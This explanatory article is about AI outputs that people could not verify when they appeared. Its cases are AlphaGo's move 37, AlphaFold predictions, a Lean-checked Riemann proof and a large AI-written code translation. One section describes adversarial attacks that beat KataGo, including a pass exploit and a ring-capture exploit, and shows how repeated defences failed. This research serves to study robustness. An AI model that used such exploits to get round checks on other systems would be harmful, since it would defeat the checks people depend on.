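# AI outputs that experts could not verify when they appeared, and what later settled them

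## What does it mean that people cannot verify an AI's output?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes produce work that even the best-qualified people cannot judge by examining it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, move 37, that professional commentators thought was a mistake. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and no biologist could confirm from a predicted shape alone that the real molecule folded that way. In May 2026 Claude, an AI model from the company Anthropic, translated Bun, a program of 535,496 lines, from one programming language into another in 11 days, according to Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). On November 20, 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture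 about prime numbers, written as 17 million lines of code that no person had read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, gives the line count.

In all four cases, people could see the whole output, but looking at it did not settle whether it was any good. The move was on the board, for example, and anyone with enough disk space could download the proof. The rest of the game settled the question in one case, and a laboratory measurement, a set of automatic tests and a proof-checking program settled it in the others.

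### Four questions that run together

"Nobody can verify this" can mean several different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing. There are at least four questions:

1. Is the output correct?
2. Can an expert tell by reading it?
3. Can anything else tell?
4. Does anyone understand why it is correct?

Whether an AI's output is correct doesn't depend on whether anyone can verify it. A predicted protein shape, for example, either matches the molecule or doesn't, even before a laboratory has measured it.

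What an expert can tell by reading a text depends on the expert, the time available and the text's length, whether or not AI wrote it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis (a broader form of Riemann's conjecture) that Alessandro Masullo wrote without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted it online. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported finding problems in it with the help of AI models. Checking with AI may have settled within hours a question that months of expert reading had not.

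The same split appears in Alpöge's proof, which is far too long to read. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one independent program checked all of it in under 28 minutes.

Verifying a proof is also different from understanding it. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they were, meaning how much of each proof people had understood (Tao, 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He put first a result about the equations for frictionless fluids, which came with a paper that people can read. Next was a result about fluids with friction, whose general strategy was clear but which still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only as code. All three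 came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step, so the ranking has little to do with how likely each is to be right. Two days later Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, had a 265-page working guide to the Riemann proof, but it still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

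### Why checking can be easier than producing

Take the number 8,633 and look for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, that multiply to give it. The plain method is to try the prime numbers in order. 2 fails, 3 fails, 5 fails, and so does everything up to 83. The 24th prime, 89, finally divides 8,633 and leaves 97. A person who receives the answer from somebody else has one multiplication to do:

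89 × 97 = 8,900 − 267 = 8,633.

Multiplying the factors together is just as conclusive whether they came from a careful mathematician, an unreliable AI system or a lucky guesser. An untrustworthy source can therefore still be useful.

The difference grows quickly as the primes get larger. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that if the two primes have 1,000 digits each, confirming them takes a split second and finding them is practically impossible. The security of the internet depends on this difference.

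But "practically impossible" means impossible by known methods, and a better method can make the search unnecessary. For example, 8,633 is 16 less than 8,649, so it equals 93² − 4², which factors as (93 − 4) × (93 + 4) = 89 × 97. This method, which goes back to Fermat, works so well here because the two factors are close together. Nobody has proved that there is no cleverer shortcut for large numbers in general.

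The general version of this puzzle, the P versus NP problem, is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers think the answer is no. The problem dates from 1971 and was still open on November 25, 2026, when Maier, in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (2026), described a public attempt on it by a group of AI agents. Two days earlier, Anthropic and then OpenAI had released proofs of a central algebraic analogue, according to Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Basu and Sabin, in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026), also reported rumours that AI models have found mathematical results too dangerous to publish. These rumours are poor evidence, but they are a reason not to promise that factoring will stay hard.

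How easy an output is to check also depends on what it claims. If the claim is that 8,641 has no factors apart from 1 and itself, there is no pair of numbers to multiply. If 8,641 did have other factors, at least one would be smaller than its square root, which is just under 93. The straightforward check is therefore to divide 8,641 by each of the 24 primes up to 89, which is the same work as searching for a factor. For some problems, a certificate, which is a piece of extra information, makes a negative claim quick to confirm, and mathematicians have such certificates for prime numbers. But many important claims amount to negative ones. "This program never crashes" means that no possible input makes it crash, and "This is the best move" means that no other move is better.

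### A task without a quick check

Tasks range from easy to nearly impossible to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay that circulated in 2025, puts sudoku at the easy end. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. A novel diet is at the hard end because it takes one sentence to propose but years to test on a population.

People can understand an AI's output and still be unable to verify it. Suppose an AI system writes a ten-year plan for a city's water supply, and every member of the council understands it. An accountant can check the sums, and an engineer can say whether the pipes are wide enough. But the claim that matters is that the city will do better with this plan than with the alternatives, and the direct way to find out is to follow it for ten years. By then the city has spent the money, and the result is still hard to interpret.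 A drought in the sixth year could ruin a good plan, a run of wet winters could rescue a bad one, and nobody can observe how the city would have done with a different plan. Residents may also disagree about whether success meant cheap water or full reservoirs.

People can make an output easier to verify by preparing the check in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases do much the same for code. According to *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. The essay lists what helps: an agreed standard of success, fast checks, the ability to run many checks at once, little noise, and a graded score that ranks one attempt above another. The water plan does badly on nearly all of these. If the essay is right, AI systems will be strongest where good checks already exist,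 and their most famous successes will make such checks seem more widely available than they are. People disagree about whether checking an output will remain easier than producing it as the systems improve.

### Verification gap, checker and specification

The *verification gap* is the difference between what an AI system can produce and what people can confirm about it at the time. The definition specifies a time because the gap can close without any change to the output. For example, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof within a day, with every line unchanged. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a related "Measurability Gap", in which the ability to carry out work grows faster than the ability to verify it reliably. That term concerns trends across an economy, whereas a verification gap can exist for a single Go move.

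A *checker* is anything other than expert reading that decides whether an output is right, such as a game result, an experiment, a test or a proof-checking program. Another AI system can also be a checker, but *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that AI systems may share blind spots, so one may miss another's mistakes.

A *specification* states exactly what an output should achieve, and the checker compares the output against it. For the factoring problem, it was "two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,633". It is easy to leave out "both greater than 1", but without that condition the useless answer 1 × 8,633 would pass the check.

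Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a subtler example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right at first glance. But the natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement. People would discover this mistake, because Lean should reject any proof of a false statement. The mistake in the factoring problem is more dangerous because a worthless answer is accepted and nothing looks wrong.

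*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes between the claim an author states, the artefact the machine runs, and the verdict the tool reports. A sound tool guarantees that the verdict is right about the artefact, but not that the artefact matches the claim.

### Too hard to judge, or too much to read

A verification gap can arise in two ways. In a *gap of skill*, no expert could judge the output, however long they looked. AlphaGo's move was a single stone on a board, but a hundred more Go professionals would have added opinions without settling whether the move was good. In a *gap of volume*, experts could judge any part of the output but not the whole. The translated program is a clear example, since a competent programmer can read any page of it.

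*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes the problem of volume by comparing how fast decisions arrive for approval with how fast a person can properly verify them. When decisions arrive no faster than the person can verify them, the person can review each one properly. As they start to arrive faster than that, each decision gets less attention. When they arrive far faster, people keep approving them but increasingly rely on outward signs that the work is probably fine.

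By Sumner's figures, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute at its peak, or 78,000 an hour. If a careful reviewer could check 400 lines an hour, a rate assumed here for illustration, keeping up would take 195 reviewers. The finished change added more than a million lines, which would take one such reviewer at least 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

Length alone is a poor guide to the kind of gap. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) observes that a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be quick to assess.

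Adding reviewers or checking a sample of the pages can help when there is too much output to check, but does little when reviewers lack the skill to judge it. Even when volume is the problem, parts that each look sound may not work together. Sumner describes a bug in code that handed a block of memory to another component to close later, then released the memory itself straight away. The other component would later have released it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, and a reader had to know how the other component behaved to see anything wrong.

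Some outputs have both problems. Alpöge's proof is too long for anyone to read. Tao's first impression was that it also draws on several of the most demanding areas of modern number theory, so few people would be able to judge even parts of it.

### Comparing one case with another

To compare cases as different as a board game and a proof, it helps to put the same questions to each:

1. Who could judge the output when it appeared?
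2. What checker did people use?
3. How long did the check take?
4. What did it establish?
5. What did it leave open?

An AI output that experts could easily verify serves as a baseline. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved in eight pages that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical exceptions to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, and number theorists had been trying to rule them out for decades. Mathematicians soon shortened the argument to six pages and then five, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026). Specialists could judge the proof by reading it alone, and the site estimates that the five-page version takes an expert a few hours. Reading it establishes that the theorem is true, but doesn't explain why mathematicians missed a five-page proof for so long, a question raised by Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London.

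## Why could no expert judge AlphaGo's move 37, and what settled it?

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a stone, or a connected group of stones, by filling every empty point next to it, and captured stones come off the board. The rules take minutes to learn, but there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, far too many for any computer to search through.

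In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Move 37 came in the second game, on March 10, with AlphaGo playing Black.

### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it down towards the edge. The opponent usually gets some territory along the edge, and the attacker gets influence in the middle. A shoulder hit is normally played on the fourth line from the edge or closer. AlphaGo played on the fifth, which leaves the opponent a wider strip of territory. *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo*, an article on the Go-teaching site Go Magic, explains that the move therefore seemed to give Lee territory instead of limiting it.

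Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, was commentating in English. In *What was so great about Move 37?*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, a viewer recalls that Redmond put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it, apparently thinking somebody had entered the move wrongly. Redmond later called the move "creative" and "unique", and another professional, An Younggil, called it "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit", according to The Daily Omnivore's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* (2024). Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply.

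Fan Hui, the European champion, found the move odd at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it fitted with the black stones already on the board. He had lost five games to AlphaGo in October 2015 and had then spent months advising DeepMind, so he had learned to expect good moves from AlphaGo. He may well have been right about this one, but other professionals could not tell how much of his opinion came from the position and how much from that experience.

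The game as a whole was just as hard to judge. The American Go E-Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AlphaGo's estimates had strongly favoured it from about halfway through, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo relied on two kinds of neural network and a search. A *policy network* gives each possible move in a position a probability. DeepMind first trained one on human games to predict a human player's next move, then improved a second version by having it play against earlier versions of itself. A *value network* estimates which side will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on the results of such self-play.

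The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, combined them by repeating the same steps many times before each move:

1. Starting from the current position, follow a line of promising moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined.
2. Estimate who will win from there. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a very fast, rough playout to the end of the game.
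3. Use that estimate to update the average result of every move along the line.

At the end, AlphaGo played the move that the search had tried most often.

In the first step, the search picks the move with the highest total of its average result so far and a bonus for moves worth exploring. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the move's probability according to the network trained on human games and N is how often the search has already tried it. Suppose P is 30% for an obvious move and 1 in 10,000 for a strange one. After the search has tried the obvious move 2,999 times, its bonus is proportional to 0.3/3,000, or 0.0001, the same as for the strange move if it is still untried. The probabilities learned from human games therefore guide the search at the start and matter less as results come in.

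Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, uses this design to infer where the move came from. The human-trained network rated the move very unlikely, and the fast playouts also imitated human play, so its high score probably came from the value network, which had learned from self-play. Bailey adds that both the training and the search involved chance, so a second AlphaGo trained the same way might never have found the move.

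### What "1 in 10,000" measures

Google, DeepMind's parent company, wrote after the match that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. This number estimates how often a human player would choose that move in that position, though people often repeat it as a measure of how brilliant the move was or how likely it was to succeed. A separate part of AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning.

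A low probability that a human would play a move doesn't show whether the move is good or bad. In most positions a player has hundreds of legal moves, and humans almost never play most of them because they are terrible. Google gave the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for a move that Lee played two games later.

KataGo, a free program that is now much stronger than AlphaGo was in 2016, gives a very different number, about 25% before any search. That figure is for a recent KataGo network and comes from the program's main developer, David Wu, who joined the discussion in *What was so great about Move 37?*. The network learned from self-play, not human games, so the 25% is a strong program's estimate of how promising the move is. A move that people would almost never consider can still be one of the first that such a program searches.

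### Why one win settles so little

In the usual story, the game itself proved the commentators wrong. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) writes that move 37 "proved to be decisive" and that, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win.

But a player can win after a bad move, and a stronger player often does. Suppose AlphaGo would win 80% of games if it played the best move at move 37, and the shoulder hit was a mistake that cut this to 75%. AlphaGo would still probably win. Telling 75% from 80% with any confidence would take about a thousand games after each move, and the match in Seoul provided only one game after the shoulder hit.

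Yoo Changhyuk, a Korean professional of the highest rank, thought instead that Lee lost because of mistakes late in the game, when he was short of time. His comment appears in Google's log of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016).

A better test is to go back to the position before the move and compare the alternatives. For each plausible move, a strong program searches for the best play by both sides and estimates the result. The shoulder hit was the best move if it comes out ahead of the others, or one of several good moves if it ties for first. Go is a finite game with no hidden information, so a perfect answer exists in principle, but nobody can compute it for a full-sized board. The best available test is therefore analysis by a program stronger than the players.

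DeepMind published a detailed commentary on the match in September 2016, with analysis by Fan Hui and two leading Chinese professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang. According to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016), the commentary included AlphaGo's assessments during play. These assessments help explain why AlphaGo chose move 37, but they are weak evidence that the move was good, because they came from the same networks that chose it.

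Independent programs gave a more useful answer. In December 2019, almost four years after the game, AI Sensei published KataGo's analysis of it in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). KataGo would have played one exchange of moves first, and then the same shoulder hit.

Wu's later account supports move 37 as a sound move, but not its legendary reputation. KataGo's evaluation of the position hardly changes during move 37 and the next two or three moves. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. Another participant in the discussion reports that KataGo ranks move 37 as very good but not the best, and Lee's reply as the best available. An Younggil had called that reply "exquisite" at the time, so at least one professional was better able to judge Lee's reply than move 37 itself.

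The commentators who suspected a mistake were therefore wrong, and the story that the move decided the game is also wrong. The evidence is informal, because Wu and the others describe what they saw in the program but don't publish a full table of alternatives. But anyone can download KataGo and repeat the comparison.

Wu also says that looking longer would not have helped the professionals, because the sequences that follow the shoulder hit are fairly obvious and contain no hidden tactical trick. The hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be useful over the next 50 to 100 moves. Professionals in 2016 had no experience suggesting that this kind of exchange could be good in this kind of position. Wu doubts that anyone could put a real explanation into words, because the judgement rests on a feel for many similar positions.

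### Move 78, a brilliant move that should have failed

On March 13, in the fourth game, AlphaGo was about ten points ahead when Lee played move 78 in the middle of the board. AlphaGo replied badly, lost its lead, and resigned after move 180. Redmond called Lee's move "really brilliant".

Hassabis wrote during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was move 79, its reply to Lee. AlphaGo's value network still put its chance of winning at around 70% at that point, and the estimate did not collapse until move 87, as NPR's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) reported. DeepMind's programmers said they were not good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses themselves, so they needed an opponent like Lee to find one.

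Move 78 was applauded, but according to Go Magic, modern computer analysis shows that it should not have worked and that AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after it. The article names no program and gives no figures, so this is weaker evidence than the analysis of move 37. If it is right, the result of the game made the move look sounder than it was. The move was still an excellent choice against AlphaGo, because it led to a position that AlphaGo handled badly. The result of a game tests only how well a move works against that opponent, not whether it is the best move against perfect play.

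### What a winning record leaves open

A long series of games is much better evidence of a program's strength than a single game. After the match in Seoul, an improved AlphaGo won 60 out of 60 online games against top players, and then beat Ke Jie, China's strongest player, 3–0. These results established that the program was stronger than the people it played. A mathematical proof can cover every possible case, but these results cover only the games played, so they don't show how AlphaGo would do against an opponent that plays in a way it has never met.

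Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such an opponent for KataGo, a program that learns by playing against itself. They trained an attacking program that played only against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games. During its search, the attacker could query KataGo's network in any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see the network's internal numbers. It trained first against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one each time it was winning often enough.

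The first attack got KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules that computers use. The attack won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against KataGo with that rule in place, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 test games.

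KataGo lost less often when it searched more, but it still lost most games. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, but it lost more than 95% of games at that setting. At 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home equipment, it lost 72% of 50 games.

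The attacker is a poor Go player that beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs. A ranking by playing strength cannot represent this circle, so KataGo's results against strong players did not reveal the weakness.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would be practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the same idea against several other leading programs.

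### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with these rings as starting points for a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the result, and repeated this for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They chose it because KataGo's network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and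 Wu had suggested that it might learn a local rule for deciding whether stones are safe, which fails on large rings.

*Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, adds a figure for the December 2023 version at a higher level of search. The main results were:

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
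| KataGo in May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo in December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

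Every defence in the table failed against an attacker trained to beat it. The table doesn't show whether KataGo became safer from one year to the next, because the attackers differ from row to row. Protecting KataGo from a known attack was easy, but a new variation usually beat the defence, even when a human would barely notice the difference. The team also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but worked less well against deeper search.

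The vision transformer's failure suggests that the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that only plays against itself may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake.

This weakness matters when KataGo is used to judge other players' moves. Several programs trained in a similar way share it, so their agreement about a position is weaker evidence than it seems. KataGo also makes ordinary mistakes. In *Analyzing KataGo*, a thesis from the University of Alberta, it succeeded in 90.8% of games against a program that plays certain endgames perfectly. Neither problem weakens the verdict on move 37 much. With only 36 stones on the board, there was no large ring to misjudge, and the position called for broad judgement, which Wu says is these programs' greatest strength.

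The newest KataGo network in these published tests dates from May 2024, and volunteers have kept training the program since. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul. He had a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth about 18 points, and KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed by Lantz in *Go Lives*, thought that Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo in all three games, but that KataGo was far better at judging which resulting positions were good. Professionals lacked the same kind of judgement when they saw move 37.

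### Did people learn from the programs?

In the second game, Shin played a long and very complicated opening sequence without a mistake. Morse says Shin had memorised the answers from KataGo.

Professionals noticed a change soon after the match with Lee. Zhou Ruiyang, a world champion, said in comments published by Google DeepMind (2017) that AlphaGo made players feel freer and that no move was impossible any more.

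Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked for a change in professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured what they call strategic tension, meaning how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. They repeatedly added a stone at random, used KataGo to see which groups of stones and contested areas became safer or weaker together, and turned the results into a network of links. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, which is high when one move can affect many areas at once. For each period, they added up the average tension over the first 200 moves.

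The rise in that figure over the 47 years is statistically significant (R² = 0.643, p = 0.002). The figure was fairly flat until 2007, rose faster after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then stayed above its old level. The rise began well before AlphaGo, around the time the first reasonably strong Go programs appeared. That timing fits with players learning from computers, but comparing periods cannot rule out other causes.

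Higher tension doesn't mean better play either. Beginners' games have more of it than masters' games, and random moves produce even more. Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled than they used to, as strong programs do. They don't always cope with this, and their error rate rises through the middle of the game as the fights accumulate. Cerioli and colleagues also cite earlier research that links exposure to AI with better and more original moves, but with players settling on fewer patterns.

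Wu guesses that people have benefited mainly from quick and reliable feedback, since a player can now check every move after a game. He thinks new openings have helped less, because a small advantage in the opening matters to a top program, but human players make larger mistakes later on.

Something similar may have happened in chess. Hassabis says that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess from the rules alone and still came up with new strategies. Whoever started the discussion in *What was so great about Move 37?* writes that grandmasters apparently learned some strategies from it, but gives no details.

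Players can also follow the programs without understanding them. An amateur Go player in the same discussion says some opening sequences have almost disappeared from games at that level since AlphaGo. Playing them would not lose the game, but amateurs gave them up because they had heard that the programs rate them as bad. They are not strong enough to see why.

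## How do biologists know when a predicted protein structure is right?

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and each amino acid in the chain is called a *residue*. Most proteins fold into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what they do. A structure prediction uses the order of the residues to estimate the positions of the protein's atoms.

Biologists can read the order of a protein's amino acids from DNA quickly and cheaply, but measuring the protein's shape can take months. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they grow a crystal of the protein and record how it scatters X-rays. In cryo-electron microscopy, they combine images of many frozen copies of the molecule. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured shapes, holds roughly 250,000 structures.

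AlphaFold 2 learned from that archive. For a new protein, it also uses related proteins in other species. If two residues tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded molecule. By 2022 DeepMind's public database held predictions for about 214 million proteins.

An expert can reject some predictions on sight because atoms overlap or bonds bend at impossible angles, but a plausible prediction can still be wrong. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, examined 102 predictions, which looked slightly better than the measured structures of the same proteins. In the predictions, 98% of residues had the expected backbone angles, against 97% in the measured structures. Only 0.2% of the side chains, the groups of atoms that stick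 out from the backbone, had unusual arrangements, against 1.5% in the measured structures.

Predictions can leave out the irregularities of real proteins. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an enzyme with slightly bent helices. Most research groups predicted longer, straight helices, which a biologist judging by neatness would have wrongly preferred.

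### Predicting shapes that nobody has published

Since 1994 the main test of prediction methods has been the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which takes place every two years. It is a blind test, meaning that people submit predictions before the true answer is public:

1. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures that they have measured, or are about to measure, and have not yet published.
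2. The organisers release the order of the residues.
3. Research groups submit up to five predictions for each protein.
4. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the category they judge, compare the predictions with the measured structures.

The best-known score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted backbone over the measured one as closely as it can, then averages the percentages of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å) of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring residues are about 3.8 Å apart.

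Suppose a protein has 200 residues, and a prediction places 150 of them within 1 Å of their experimental positions, 180 within 2 Å, 190 within 4 Å and all 200 within 8 Å. The score is the average of the four percentages, (75 + 90 + 95 + 100)/4 = 90. Researchers treat a score above 90 as close to experimental quality, though a quarter of the residues in this example are still more than 1 Å out of place.

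Predictions rarely scored that high before 2020. AlphaFold 2 did so for most of the proteins in that year's test, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024). All three work at Google DeepMind, but CASP's organisers give much the same account. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) puts the median of the best scores in 2020 above 90.

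Scores for single proteins have hardly risen since. In the 2024 round, 110 groups submitted more than 128,000 predictions. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most of the best ones agree with experiment as closely as the measurements allow. Once predictions are that close, the test can no longer show whether a newer program is better. In three cases, the assessors used predictions to suggest improvements to the measured structures.

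CASP also shows where the methods fail. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of the 2024 structures made of several molecules were very difficult to predict, and each group got only about a quarter of those right. Antibodies attached to their targets were especially hard. AlphaFold usually uses shared evolutionary history to work out which residues touch, and an antibody and its target have no such history. Predictions of RNA structures were poor unless someone had already measured a similar structure. RNA is a molecule related to DNA.

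The 2026 round concentrated on these weak points, according to CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction*. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (2026), 毛 and 杨 report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. Their information comes from the supercomputing centre and includes ranks but no accuracy scores, so it doesn't show how closely the winning predictions matched the experimental structures.

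The team from Tianjin ran several prediction programs and then chose among the results. That helps only if there is a good way to estimate a prediction's quality before anyone has measured the protein's structure.

### How to read AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold gives every residue a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the prediction would do on a test called lDDT. For each residue, lDDT compares the distances to its neighbours in the prediction with the same distances in the measured structure. It finds the percentage that match to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, then averages the four percentages. A pLDDT of 90 therefore means a predicted lDDT score of 90, not a 90% chance of being right. Biologists usually treat scores above 90 as very high confidence and scores below 70 as low.

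Because pLDDT covers only each residue's surroundings, it can't show whether two distant parts of a protein are correctly placed relative to each other. AlphaFold provides a second measure for this, the *predicted aligned error* (PAE). For each pair of residues, PAE estimates how far out of place, in ångströms, one residue would be if the predicted and true structures were aligned at the other. A low PAE indicates high confidence in the residues' relative positions.

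The human protein p53, which helps prevent cancer, shows how the two measures work together. Roughly residues 95 to 290 of its 393 form a compact core that attaches to DNA. Most of the core scores above 90, and experiments have confirmed its shape. Most of the first 60 residues score low, and AlphaFold draws them as a loose strand. The exact path of that strand is unreliable, but the low scores are still useful because this part of p53 has no fixed shape on its own.

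Four copies of p53 join together at a small region further along the chain. AlphaFold also predicts this region's shape with fairly high confidence, but the PAE between the region and the core is high, so the picture is not a reliable guide to how the two are arranged.

These scores come from the same program as the prediction, just as AlphaGo's estimates of its chances came from the networks that chose its moves. But DeepMind trained AlphaFold to produce them by comparing its predictions with measured structures, and researchers can test the scores in the same way. DeepMind found that pLDDT was as likely to be too low as too high, and that its correlation with the true lDDT was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. The score is therefore good on average but can still be well off for any one residue.

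In a harder test in CASP's 2024 round, groups received about 8,000 AlphaFold predictions for each protein and had to pick the most accurate. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that predictions picked by AlphaFold's own scores were typically only about 0.02 below the best available on the lDDT scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Those picked by the best independent methods were about 0.05 below.

AI systems that predict protein structures can't necessarily tell which of their predictions are right. Zheng (2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on predicting protein structures in *Dream-Folding-Bench*. With access to databases they did reasonably well, but they were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

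Scores for how two proteins fit together need more care. EMBL-EBI's *Confidence metrics used in the AlphaFold Database multimers* warns that floppy regions can distort one of the most widely used scores, even when they are far from where the proteins touch. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, convert such scores into probabilities. The principle is to check, among predictions whose true structures are known, how often those with a given score were good.

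### Comparing predictions with X-ray measurements

Terwilliger and colleagues tested how far biologists can trust even the confident parts of a prediction. Scientists use X-ray data to map where the electrons in a crystal are, then fit a model of the protein into the map. The researchers compared 102 AlphaFold predictions with maps they had calculated without using the published models. They had used AlphaFold predictions to help make the maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

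Some predictions matched almost perfectly, but the average correlation between prediction and map was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the published models. Part of the gap came from predictions that were slightly stretched or bent overall. When the researchers warped the predictions to remove this distortion, the correlation rose only to 0.67, which means many smaller errors remained.

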